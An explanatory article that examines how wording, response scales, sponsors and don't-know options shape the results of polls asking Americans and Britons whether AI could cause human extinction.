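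The 2025 poll used a probability sample of 4,446 adults. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives a margin of error of 1.5 points, including a small allowance for weighting. The 58% is therefore one of the most precise figures on the subject, though the statement people agreed with was vague.

### The AI Policy Institute's 76%

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its first poll in the summer of 2023 to announce its launch. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from July 18 to 21, with a published margin of error of 3.3 points. AIPI reported in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. However, the question was about concern rather than belief, and the 76% includes voters who were only somewhat concerned.

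The subject of AIPI's question was reasonable, since Monmouth, an independent university pollster, had asked about a threat to the existence of the human race in almost the same words six months earlier. The bigger problem was the answer scale. Monmouth offered two answers for worried people and two for everyone else, while AIPI offered three levels of concern and only one answer, "not at all", for people who weren't concerned.

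A voter who was "not too" concerned therefore had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". In Monmouth's poll, 28% had chosen "not too worried". If most such people answered "somewhat" in AIPI's poll, that would explain most or all of the 21-point gap between the two headline shares. Similar shares answered "not at all" in both polls (16% in Monmouth's and 18% in AIPI's), which supports this explanation.

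AIPI's scale would be acceptable as a measure of how much concern people feel, from none upward. But the total for the top three answers would then include everyone who feels any concern, and a fair summary would have made that clear.

AIPI drew its respondents from YouGov's panel, so its result can also be compared with those from YouGov's own question. YouGov's headline share was 46% three months before AIPI's poll and 43% four months after it. AIPI polled voters and YouGov polled all adults, but that difference is far too small to explain a gap of about 30 points. Most of the gap must come from the wording, the scale and the earlier questions. If AIPI had counted only voters who were extremely or very concerned, its headline share would have been 43%.

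Some newspapers were more careful than the sponsor. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* correctly described the 76% as voters who expressed worry, but then described them as worried that machines "will" pose a threat, a stronger claim than "could".

### How sponsors influence polls

AIPI campaigns for caution. In its release, it said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It described its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. AIPI benefits from a high figure, both because of that mission and because it planned to use polling to persuade lawmakers.

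This doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the answers. YouGov conducted the interviews, and AIPI published the full results, which show how it arrived at 76%. But a sponsor still has plenty of influence, because it can choose the topics, the order of the questions and the answer options, and it writes the summary that most reporters read.

AIPI also gave voters brief arguments before many of its policy questions. After reading such arguments, 82% said "we should go slowly and deliberately" with AI and 8% wanted to speed up. Few people would object to doing something deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how much progress voters would give up.

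The release contained at least two errors, apparently through carelessness. Its opening lines gave 83% as the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, but its list of findings gave 86%, which matches the detailed results. It also contrasted 72% who wanted to slow AI development with 8% who wanted to speed it up. According to AI Impacts, 12% took the opposite side on the question that produced the 72%. The 8% seems to come from a different question, about going slowly and deliberately.

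One way to look for a sponsor's influence is to compare polls that used the same statement. In the summer of 2023, three organisations asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority:

| Poll | Agreed | Disagreed | Agreed, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June | 59% | 26% | 69% |
| YouGov, June | 55% | 18% | 75% |
| AIPI, July | 70% | 11% | 86% |

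AIPI's figure was the highest, even though its voters judged the same statement. Earlier questions in the poll could be the cause. If AI Impacts' list follows the questionnaire's order, voters had already been asked whether AI might cause a catastrophe and whether it threatened the human race. But AIPI also polled voters instead of all adults, and did so several weeks later, so the table can't prove that the sponsor made the difference.

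A sponsor's views are a poor guide to its results. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too, and that its decision to release a survey may depend on what it finds. Yet Rethink Priorities published the 9% estimate for extinction within ten years, one of the lowest headline figures in any of these polls. A pollster with no campaign won't necessarily ask a cautious question either. Quinnipiac has none, and its headline share is only 3 points below AIPI's.

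### Quinnipiac's 73%

On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac reported that 73% of adults in a national poll were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". For its May survey, Quinnipiac's live interviewers called random landlines and mobile phones and reached 1,316 adults, with a margin of error of 3.4 points after weighting (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the September poll was similar, its margin was also between 3 and 4 points.

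Quinnipiac's scale was more balanced than AIPI's, with two answers on each side, but its wording was unusually weak. "Future" includes systems that nobody has built, "could" refers only to possibility, and "potentially" repeats it. A respondent who considers today's AI harmless could still be concerned about a system that someone might invent decades from now. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) kept "could" but described the concern as fear.

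The 38% who were very concerned are harder to attribute to slight worry about a remote possibility, because people with only that worry would more naturally have answered "somewhat". Monmouth asked a similar question and found that 25% were "very worried", though different pollsters ran the two polls, three and a half years apart.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down. At least 43% of adults were therefore concerned about human survival but did not choose the option to stop. Some of them may have thought a halt was impossible or would help China. Others probably considered the danger real but small enough to manage.

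Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more:

| More concerned about | Share |
|---|---|
| Humans using AI to harm humanity | 52% |
| Autonomous AI agents harming humanity | 33% |
| No harm to humanity (volunteered) | 2% |
| No opinion | 12% |

The 73% could include people who worry about terrorists using AI to design a deadly virus, so it does not measure how many Americans fear that AI will turn against people. At least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger.

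The share of Americans who fear autonomous AI may be larger than the third who chose it, because respondents had to pick one danger. Someone who feared both, but was slightly more afraid of people using AI to do harm, counted only towards the 52%. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean of computing at Quinnipiac, said in the Quinnipiac University Poll release that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More respondents did choose that answer, but the poll didn't measure how much more worried they were.

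The two answers also cover more than extinction. "Harm to humanity" could mean fraud, propaganda or mass unemployment, and people already use AI for the first two. Some of the 52% may have been comparing a familiar problem with a speculative one. To learn which danger people consider the greater threat to survival, Quinnipiac would have to ask how concerned they are about each causing human extinction.

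## Polls that asked whether extinction is likely or important

In late October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is higher than might be expected, because calling extinction likely takes a stronger belief than agreeing that AI might threaten humanity. About seven months later, The Argument found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two top issues.

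### Yahoo's five predictions

YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo from October 23 to 27, 2025. It gave them five predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to "come true at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not very likely | Not likely at all | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 26% | 10% | 64% |
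| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 27% | 10% | 63% |
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 32% | 14% | 53% |

A majority called each prediction likely, even though some are hard to reconcile. At least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) must have thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too advanced to control. Both could come true, because people might lose control of a system no more intelligent than they are, but few respondents can have had that in mind. It is more probable that many chose "somewhat likely" for anything they could imagine happening.

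Respondents used "likely" just as loosely in their answers about the end of humanity. In the previous question, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, 29% an equally positive and negative one, and 10% a mostly positive one, while 13% were not sure. At least 6% of adults therefore thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Those answers are consistent only if "likely" meant much less than probable to them. A person could put the chance of destruction at one in four, call that somewhat likely, and still expect AI to do a lot of good.

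The 20% who answered "very likely" are harder to explain in this way. If Yahoo had reported only that group, its figure would have been lower than The Argument's.

### Why one poll found 53% and the other 27%

The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. According to its public summary, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The summary doesn't include the exact question, the answer options or any time limit, and only paying subscribers can see the full results. Several explanations for the 26-point gap can still be tested.

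Chance is not a serious explanation for the difference between Yahoo's poll and The Argument's. Yahoo's poll had a published margin of error of 3.1 points. If weighting reduced the precision of The Argument's poll by a similar proportion, the margin of error on the difference between the two is about 4 points.

The difference in population can't explain the gap either. Even if a third of adults were not registered to vote, and all of them thought AI will probably destroy humanity, adding them to The Argument's voters would raise the 27% only to 51%.

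It is implausible that half the people who expected disaster changed their minds in seven months. YouGov asked the same question repeatedly, and concern rose slightly between June 2025 and spring 2026.

The answer options probably matter more. Yahoo's respondents could say they were "not sure" about the effect of AI on humanity, but not about the five predictions, so people with no opinion had to choose a side or skip the question. Suppose 15% would have chosen "not sure" if they could. If those people had split like everyone else without that option, offering it would have lowered the 53% to 45%. If they had all answered "somewhat likely", offering it would have lowered the figure to 38%, still 11 points above The Argument's.

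Asking about five predictions in a row may also have raised the result. Someone who has just called four predictions somewhat likely can easily give the same answer to the fifth, particularly after roughly twenty other questions about AI.

The time horizon could have affected the results more than any of these differences. Yahoo set no time limit. If The Argument asked only about the next few decades, its figure would be lower, just as Elsey and Moss found a lower share for ten years than for fifty. If The Argument also set no limit, the other differences must account for the whole gap.

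### "Go extinct" and "be wiped out"

The two polls also described different outcomes, since many people would say humanity had been destroyed even if some people survived. The word "destroy" is also more dramatic, which could affect people's answers even if they took both phrases to mean that everyone would die.

On July 24, 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran a small American study. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes how it tested whether people's estimates change when they are asked about humans "being wiped out", a more violent phrase than "going extinct". Some earlier surveys had used one phrase and some the other, which may explain why their results were so different.

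The 395 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group read questions with the phrase "go extinct", and the other read the same questions with "be wiped out" instead. Everyone typed in the percentage chance of this happening within 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three periods in random order. The questions covered extinction from any cause, not specifically AI.

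The answers of the two groups did not differ significantly, so the study combined them:

| | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean estimate | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Share who put the chance at 50% or higher | 6% | 13% | 30% |

A difference that is not significant may still exist. The estimates for 100 years had a standard deviation of 23 points. If each phrase went to half the participants, the margin of error on the difference between the two means was

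1.96 × 23 × √(1/198 + 1/197) = 4.5 points

The study can therefore rule out a big effect, but it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, which would be fairly large compared with a mean of 16%.

Both phrases also mean that nobody survives. The result suggests that violent language alone doesn't change estimates much, but it doesn't show how many people would count a catastrophe with survivors as the destruction of humanity. A pollster could test this by randomly giving half a sample the phrase "destroy humanity" and the other half "cause human extinction" in otherwise identical questions.

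The study is more informative about how the time frame affects answers. The share of people who considered extinction at least as likely as not was five times as high for 500 years as for 50. If the time frame affects answers about AI similarly, a time limit in The Argument's question could explain most of the gap between the polls.

### Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

The Argument reported that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their two top issues. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

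| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction unlikely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding could widen or reverse this difference. Either way, expecting extinction did not make voters much more likely to name AI as a top issue, and many who did name it had other reasons, such as jobs.

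The Argument reported in its headline that 25% of voters "think AI could end humanity and don't care". The headline understates their belief, since these voters called extinction likely, not just possible. It also exaggerates their indifference, because the 25% includes any such voter who cares about AI but ranks it third, behind the cost of living and health care.

Few voters name AI as the most important political issue without prompting. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters from June 8 to 11 to name the most important issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%, and AI did not have its own category. At most 6% could have named AI under "other", although some people worried about AI and jobs may have been counted under the economy.

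Only 1% named climate, although in a YouGov poll ten months earlier, 34% of Americans had picked climate change as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. The gap between belief and priority therefore also exists for climate change, so an explanation that applies only to AI is probably incomplete.

Limited attention is one explanation that applies to both. In an Ipsos poll, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI and that its development should slow down. But Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, told The Verge that AI is not a top answer when people are asked what is on their minds, because there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the main issues. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* quoted Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected AI to be "background music" in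 American politics that year.

### A danger that seems far away

People may also think extinction is likely but will not happen soon. A 60-year-old who expects AI to destroy humanity in the 22nd century has no personal reason to rank it above her medical bills, although she might worry about her grandchildren.

Yahoo's poll offers some support for this. In it, 53% of adults thought AI likely to destroy humanity and 47% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives. So at least 21% (53 − 32) thought AI likely to destroy humanity but did not expect it to be mostly bad for them. Those two answers are hard to reconcile for anyone who expected to be alive when it happened. In the same poll, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries.

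In a related explanation, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument thought the danger would remain theoretical for voters until it affected their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this. Jain cited the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion as a precedent. The idea had been unpopular for years, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

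Their poll showed a hint of the same pattern. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which The Argument described as the two most exposed to AI. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only two industries and factory workers were losing jobs to machines long before modern AI.

### Voters who see no difference between the parties

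People who fear extinction may also doubt that their vote can help prevent it. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at dealing with AI and 19% thought Democrats were, while 33% said neither party was good at it and 24% said the parties were about the same. Both parties got lower shares on AI than on any other issue in the poll.

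57% of voters see neither party as better on AI, so the issue gives most people little help in choosing a candidate. But this doesn't fully explain why so few called it a top issue, since a voter can distrust both parties on the cost of living and still consider it the country's biggest problem. Neither party may stand out on AI partly because parties have little reason to build a reputation on an issue that few voters mention.

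Someone can also doubt that elections will help and still believe that governments can. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, which suggests that most respondents thought government could do something.

### Weak beliefs and answers made up on the spot

One explanation is that many people who call extinction likely do not really believe it. Some may have a vague view that doesn't influence their other opinions, and others may have had no view until the pollster asked.

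In the 2018 study, 49 of the 395 participants wrote in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Nobody had asked them about this, so the true number was probably higher. The study also described a result from the researcher Spencer Greenberg, who asked two samples of more than 200 people each, both from the same website, an identical question about the chance of extinction within fifty years. The median estimate was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference that suggests the respondents did not have settled beliefs.

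Participants in the 2018 study nevertheless said they were confident in their estimates. Their median confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 80 for the next 50 years and 57 for the next 500. These ratings are weaker evidence of settled belief than they seem because, as one reader pointed out in the comments, a person who types 1% to mean "very unlikely" may be confident that extinction is very unlikely but not that the probability is 1%.

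The study also asked how much of a priority preventing extinction should be for the government, on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlation with people's estimates of the risk was between 0.18 and 0.19, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for:

0.19² = 0.036

Differences in perceived risk thus accounted for less than 4% of the differences in priority. The correlation could be weak partly because of careless or imprecise answers, which lower a correlation even when the underlying beliefs are closely related. The Argument's table shows a similarly weak link for AI, but that could have the same cause.

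Participants wanted the government to do more to prevent extinction. On average, they rated the priority it gave to this at 3.1 and the priority it should give at 5.8. But they did not have to cut funding for schools or hospitals to pay for it. Another reader suspected that people would answer similarly about education or health care.

Each of these explanations may be right for some voters. Pollsters could ask people who call extinction likely when they expect it to happen, which would show how many are thinking of the distant future. They could also ask the same people the original question again a month later. This would help identify made-up answers, because people without a settled view should change their answers more often.

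### AI on a list of dangers

AI also ranks behind several other causes when people compare possible causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of 11 possible causes and asked them to pick up to three they thought most likely. AI came fifth, one percentage point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. A year earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list.

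| Cause | Picked from a list, US, 2025 | Named without a list, Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 58% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 37% |
| An asteroid or other cosmic event | 22% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 9% |

The categories differ slightly. The British figure for nuclear war includes other weapons of mass destruction but leaves out the many people who wrote only "war". Counting them would raise the figure to 75%.

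AI had also come fifth in April 2023, when YouGov asked about concern. But a ranking shows only how dangerous people think AI is compared with everything else on the list. Suppose one respondent puts the chance of extinction at 40% from nuclear war, 30% from climate change, 25% from a pandemic and 20% from AI. She won't pick AI. Another respondent, who puts the chance from AI at one in a million and the chance from everything else even lower, will pick AI despite being far less worried about it than she is.

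Elsey and Moss's April 2023 survey shows that many people resemble the first respondent. When asked to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last among the five specific causes. Yet 22% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years. So at least 18% of adults must have thought this but either chose something else as the most likely cause or didn't choose one.

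AI ranked low in 2025 only partly because it competed with other dangers. YouGov let respondents pick up to three causes, but the 90% who gave an answer picked an average of 2.3. At least three in ten adults must therefore have left one or two choices unused. Even if that group included everyone who picked AI, another 15% of adults could have added AI to their choices and didn't.

The other items on the list may also affect which groups seem most worried about AI. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats picked climate change. Some Democrats may have left out AI because they had already used their choices on other dangers. The 6-point gap on AI is within its margin of error, which is about 7 points after weighting. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities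 suggested this was because these voters seldom named climate change, which left more room for less common answers.

Naming AI on the list probably raised its share. Rethink Priorities compared its British survey, in which 9% named AI unprompted, with a 2023 YouGov poll in which 17% picked it from a list. The reverse was true of climate change, which 58% named unprompted and 38% picked from the list. Most people in the Rethink Priorities survey filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents tended to pick only two causes, so AI's share should have been higher without a list if people already had it in mind.

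Rethink Priorities offered two possible reasons. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. In the first case, lists would create some of the concern they measure, and in the second, open questions would miss existing concern.

For Americans, the best comparison is a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, which asked respondents to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100 without giving them a list. About 7% named AI. The Argument's 27% and Yahoo's 53% came from questions that already mentioned AI, so most of the people counted in those figures would probably not have named it unprompted.

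## How wording and response scales change the figure

Between January and July 2023, pollsters who asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity reported headline shares from 9% to 76%. Public opinion changed little in that time, so most of the spread came from differences in the questions and samples. Such differences also explain most of the spread among five polls from September 2026, one of which did not ask about extinction. Researchers have measured the effects of some question features by giving randomly chosen groups different versions. For other features, the only evidence comes from comparing polls that differ in several ways at once.

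### Polls from January to July 2023

| Poll | Wording | Kind of question | Time horizon | Scale | Lowest answer counted | Don't know | Headline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | AI "could eventually pose a threat" to human existence | Worry | Eventually | 4 verbal answers | Somewhat worried | 0% | 55% |
| Public First, March | AI causes human extinction | Likelihood | 100 years | 6 odds | 1 in 10 | 28% | 26% |
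| YouGov, April | AI "will cause the end of the human race" | Concern | None | 4 verbal answers | Somewhat concerned | 11% (in November) | 46% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI causes human extinction | Likelihood | 10 years | Verbal | Moderately likely | – | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI causes human extinction | Likelihood | 50 years | Verbal | Moderately likely | – | 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May | AI could "risk humankind's future" | Agreement | None | Agree or disagree | Agree | 17% | 61% |
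| Rethink Priorities, June | AI causes human extinction | Probability | By 2100 | Any percentage | – | – | Median of 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | AI could eventually threaten human existence | Concern | Eventually | 4 verbal answers | Somewhat concerned | 6% | 76% |

The three highest shares come from the three questions that used "could", and the three lowest come from the questions with a deadline. No poll combined "could" with a deadline, so the table can't show how much each affects the share.

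Asking about concern instead of likelihood seems to have changed the figure less than changing the deadline did. In YouGov's second April poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. Neither question had a deadline. Elsey and Moss asked the same respondents the same question with only the deadline changed, and the share went from 9% to 22%.

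YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility. Including "if at all" makes the question fairly neutral in one respect, because respondents can see that it is acceptable not to be concerned.

### Polls from September 2026

| Poll | Wording | Kind of question | Time horizon | Scale | Lowest answer counted | Don't know | Headline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
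| Politico/Public First | Advanced AI will destroy humanity | Size of risk | Eventually | 5 verbal answers | Moderate risk | About 15% | 63% |
| YouGov | AI will cause the end of the human race | Concern | None | 4 verbal answers | Somewhat concerned | 18% (in spring) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| CBS News | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worry | – | – | – | – | Over 50% |
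| Quinnipiac | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Concern | None | 4 verbal answers | Somewhat concerned | About 2% | 73% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | Opinion of its pace | The present | 3 verbal answers | Too fast | About 1% | 64% |

Politico asked about the end of humanity, and YouGov and Quinnipiac also asked about extinction or human survival. AP-NORC did not, so its 64% does not measure the same thing as Politico's 63%. CBS News asked a related question, but it did not measure views on extinction either.

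### The CBS News poll

On September 18, CBS News reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS also found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall.

In the CBS poll, "harm people" covers anything from a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian to the death of everyone on Earth, so the majority would include people who worry only about car accidents. It may exclude people who fear that terrorists will use AI to create a deadly virus, because the AI would not be acting on its own. The result therefore shows that many people worry about AI escaping human control, which is one way it could cause extinction, but it doesn't measure how many fear extinction itself.

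The format of the question also affects how many people report this worry. Quinnipiac found later that month that over half of Americans worried about autonomous AI when asked about it separately, but only a third considered it a greater danger than humans using AI to do harm.

CBS may also not have offered an "unsure" option in September. In an earlier poll of 2,064 adults in May by CBS News/YouGov (2026), the published answers to AI questions add up to 100% without one. If CBS used the same format again, people with no view had to pick a side or skip the question.

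### The AP-NORC poll

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

The sample came from a probability-based panel, and this is one of the better polls of the month in its sampling. The published margin of error was 2.9 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 2.1 points, so the published margin implies a design effect of about 1.9, close to YouGov's.

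But people can think AI is developing too fast for many reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, although he also brought up the film *Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, thought AI would make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but its speed didn't bother her. A person could think AI is safe in the long run and still want schools to have more time to adapt.

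Another AP-NORC question is closer to the subject of extinction. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. At least 16% must have said this without also saying that AI is moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried the AP's story and put the 8 in 10 in its headline. The figure measures what people want from the government, not what they expect from AI. Someone can think it extremely important that airline pilots stay awake without expecting to die in a crash.

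About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Many other pollsters asked about pace in 2026, so comparing these questions helps show how much results vary when the subject stays the same.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Public First for Politico, April | 44% | – | – | – |
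| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | About 65% | 22% | 1% | About 12% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 1% |

The 65% is an estimate from YouGov's (2026) figures of 71% for Democrats, 59% for independents and 66% for Republicans. The 44%, by far the lowest figure, comes from POLITICO's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Public First conducted both that poll and the later one in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so the low figure is some evidence that its respondents are not unusually afraid of AI.

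### The number of answers on each side of the cut-point

Each poll's headline share is the sum of the response categories counted in it. Leaving out the lowest of those categories reduces the share from 63% to 37% in the Politico poll and from 73% to 38% in Quinnipiac's, even though nobody's answer changes.

The list of answers also influences which one people choose. Norbert Schwarz, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and colleagues tested this in *Response Scales* (1985) by asking German adults how much television they watched a day. In one group's list, only the highest answer was above two and a half hours, while in the other's, all but the lowest were. About 16% of the first group and 38% of the second reported watching more than two and a half hours.

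People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was normal and placed themselves relative to it. They were reporting their own habits, which they had some chance of remembering. People asked about the risk of extinction have no such memory to rely on, so the list could affect their answers even more.

A simple comparison shows how far a scale could favour a particular result. Suppose people with no opinion picked one of the offered answers at random:

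| Poll | Answers counted | Share expected from random picks | Headline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 76% |
| Politico/Public First, 2026 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 63% |
| Monmouth, 2023 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 46% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 73% |

Random picks would not produce the Politico results, in which 26% chose "moderate" and only 7% chose "no risk". But the headline share of 76% is less impressive because three of the four answers count towards it. Quinnipiac's result stands out because 73% chose one of the two concerned answers on a balanced scale, though its weak wording ("could potentially") made concern easier to express.

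### Middle options

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many experiments on American surveys in the 1970s and described them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In several, they offered a middle answer, such as keeping things as they are, to one random group but not to another. This typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 points. The middle answer drew people from both sides, so the ratio between the two outer answers usually changed little.

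Two 2023 polls on the pace of AI development fit this pattern. In March, Public First offered a middle option, and 33% wanted to slow down, 39% to continue at about the same pace and 11% to speed up. In July, the AI Policy Institute offered no middle option, and 72% wanted to slow down while 12% wanted to go faster. In both polls, about 16% had no opinion.

If the 39% in Public First's middle group had split in the same ratio as the people who took a side, three-quarters of them would have wanted to slow down:

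33% + 0.75 × 39% = 62%

That would account for 29 of the 39 points between the two polls. The other 10 could come from the institute's sample of voters, its wording, or news about AI in the months between the polls. The calculation assumes that a middle option leaves the ratio between the two sides about the same, which Schuman and Presser usually found but neither AI poll tested.

A middle option can also draw people away from a drastic answer. In the Politico poll, 48% chose a pause when the alternative was to continue. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll included an option to slow down. That option drew 47%, and only 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS also found that people wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Many of Politico's 48% probably wanted something short of a pause, but the different sample and wording could explain part of the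 18-point gap.

### Offering "don't know"

Schuman and Presser also found that when interviewers explicitly offered "don't know" or "no opinion", the share of people choosing it usually rose by 10 to 30 points. Many of them would have given an opinion without the offer.

Some people will give an opinion on something that doesn't exist. George Bishop, Robert Oldendick and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a made-up "Public Affairs Act" (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980). About a third took a side on repealing it, but far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. People have heard of AI, but many have probably never considered whether it will destroy humanity.

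Leaving out the unsure removes the gap between two of the September 2026 polls:

Politico: 63 / 85 = 74%

Quinnipiac: 73 / 98 = 74%

The don't-know option could explain the whole 10-point difference between the polls. The match may also be a coincidence, because the polls counted different things. Someone who sees a very small risk of destruction could still be somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

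This recalculation assumes that unsure people would have answered like everyone else, but the questions about pace suggest they might not. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% of respondents were not sure in February. Among the rest, 75% said "too quickly". Almost everyone answered AP-NORC's question, and only 64% said "too fast". Compared with Pew's results, nearly all of AP-NORC's extra answers were "about right" or "too slow". People with no opinion may have chosen a safe middle answer when they couldn't say they were unsure, or views may have changed in the seven months between the polls.

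The don't-know share can also distort comparisons between groups. In early 2026, YouGov asked people whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents. But only 6% of the technology workers were unsure, compared with 14% of all respondents. Excluding people who were unsure reverses the order, with 46% of technology workers concerned, compared with 48% overall. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

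### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort. Pew's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment that tested this. Pew asked one group whether they agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, and 55% did. Another group had to choose between military strength and diplomacy, and only 33% chose military strength.

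The 22-point difference comes partly from agreement bias and partly from the mention of diplomacy, which reminded people of an attractive alternative. The same two effects would probably lower the 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll if people had to choose between "AI could put humankind's future at risk" and, say, "people will be able to keep AI under control". But the drop might not be 22 points, because the effect depends on the subject and on the alternative.

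A statement's content can affect the figure more than the response format does. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute question listed by AI Impacts, 62% agreed that it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly. When the institute asked people to choose between slower and faster development, 72% chose slower. The agree-or-disagree question produced the lower figure, presumably because it included stopping AI progress.

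Agreement bias probably had little effect on Politico's 63%, because respondents rated the risk rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

### Insincere answers

In almost any survey, a few people give absurd answers because they are joking, clicking at random or misreading the question. In a 2013 poll by Public Policy Polling, 4% of American voters said they believed lizard people control society. The blogger Scott Alexander named this share of absurd answers "Lizardman's Constant". In three 2023 surveys that AI Impacts lists, 6%, 10% and 22% said AI was already smarter than people. AI Impacts adds that some of the 22% may have been thinking of intelligence in the abstract, so some of these answers may have been sincere.

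Opt-in panels are particularly unreliable for young respondents. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults* (Pew, 2024) followed up an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own probability-based panel the same question, 3% of that age group agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of people who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

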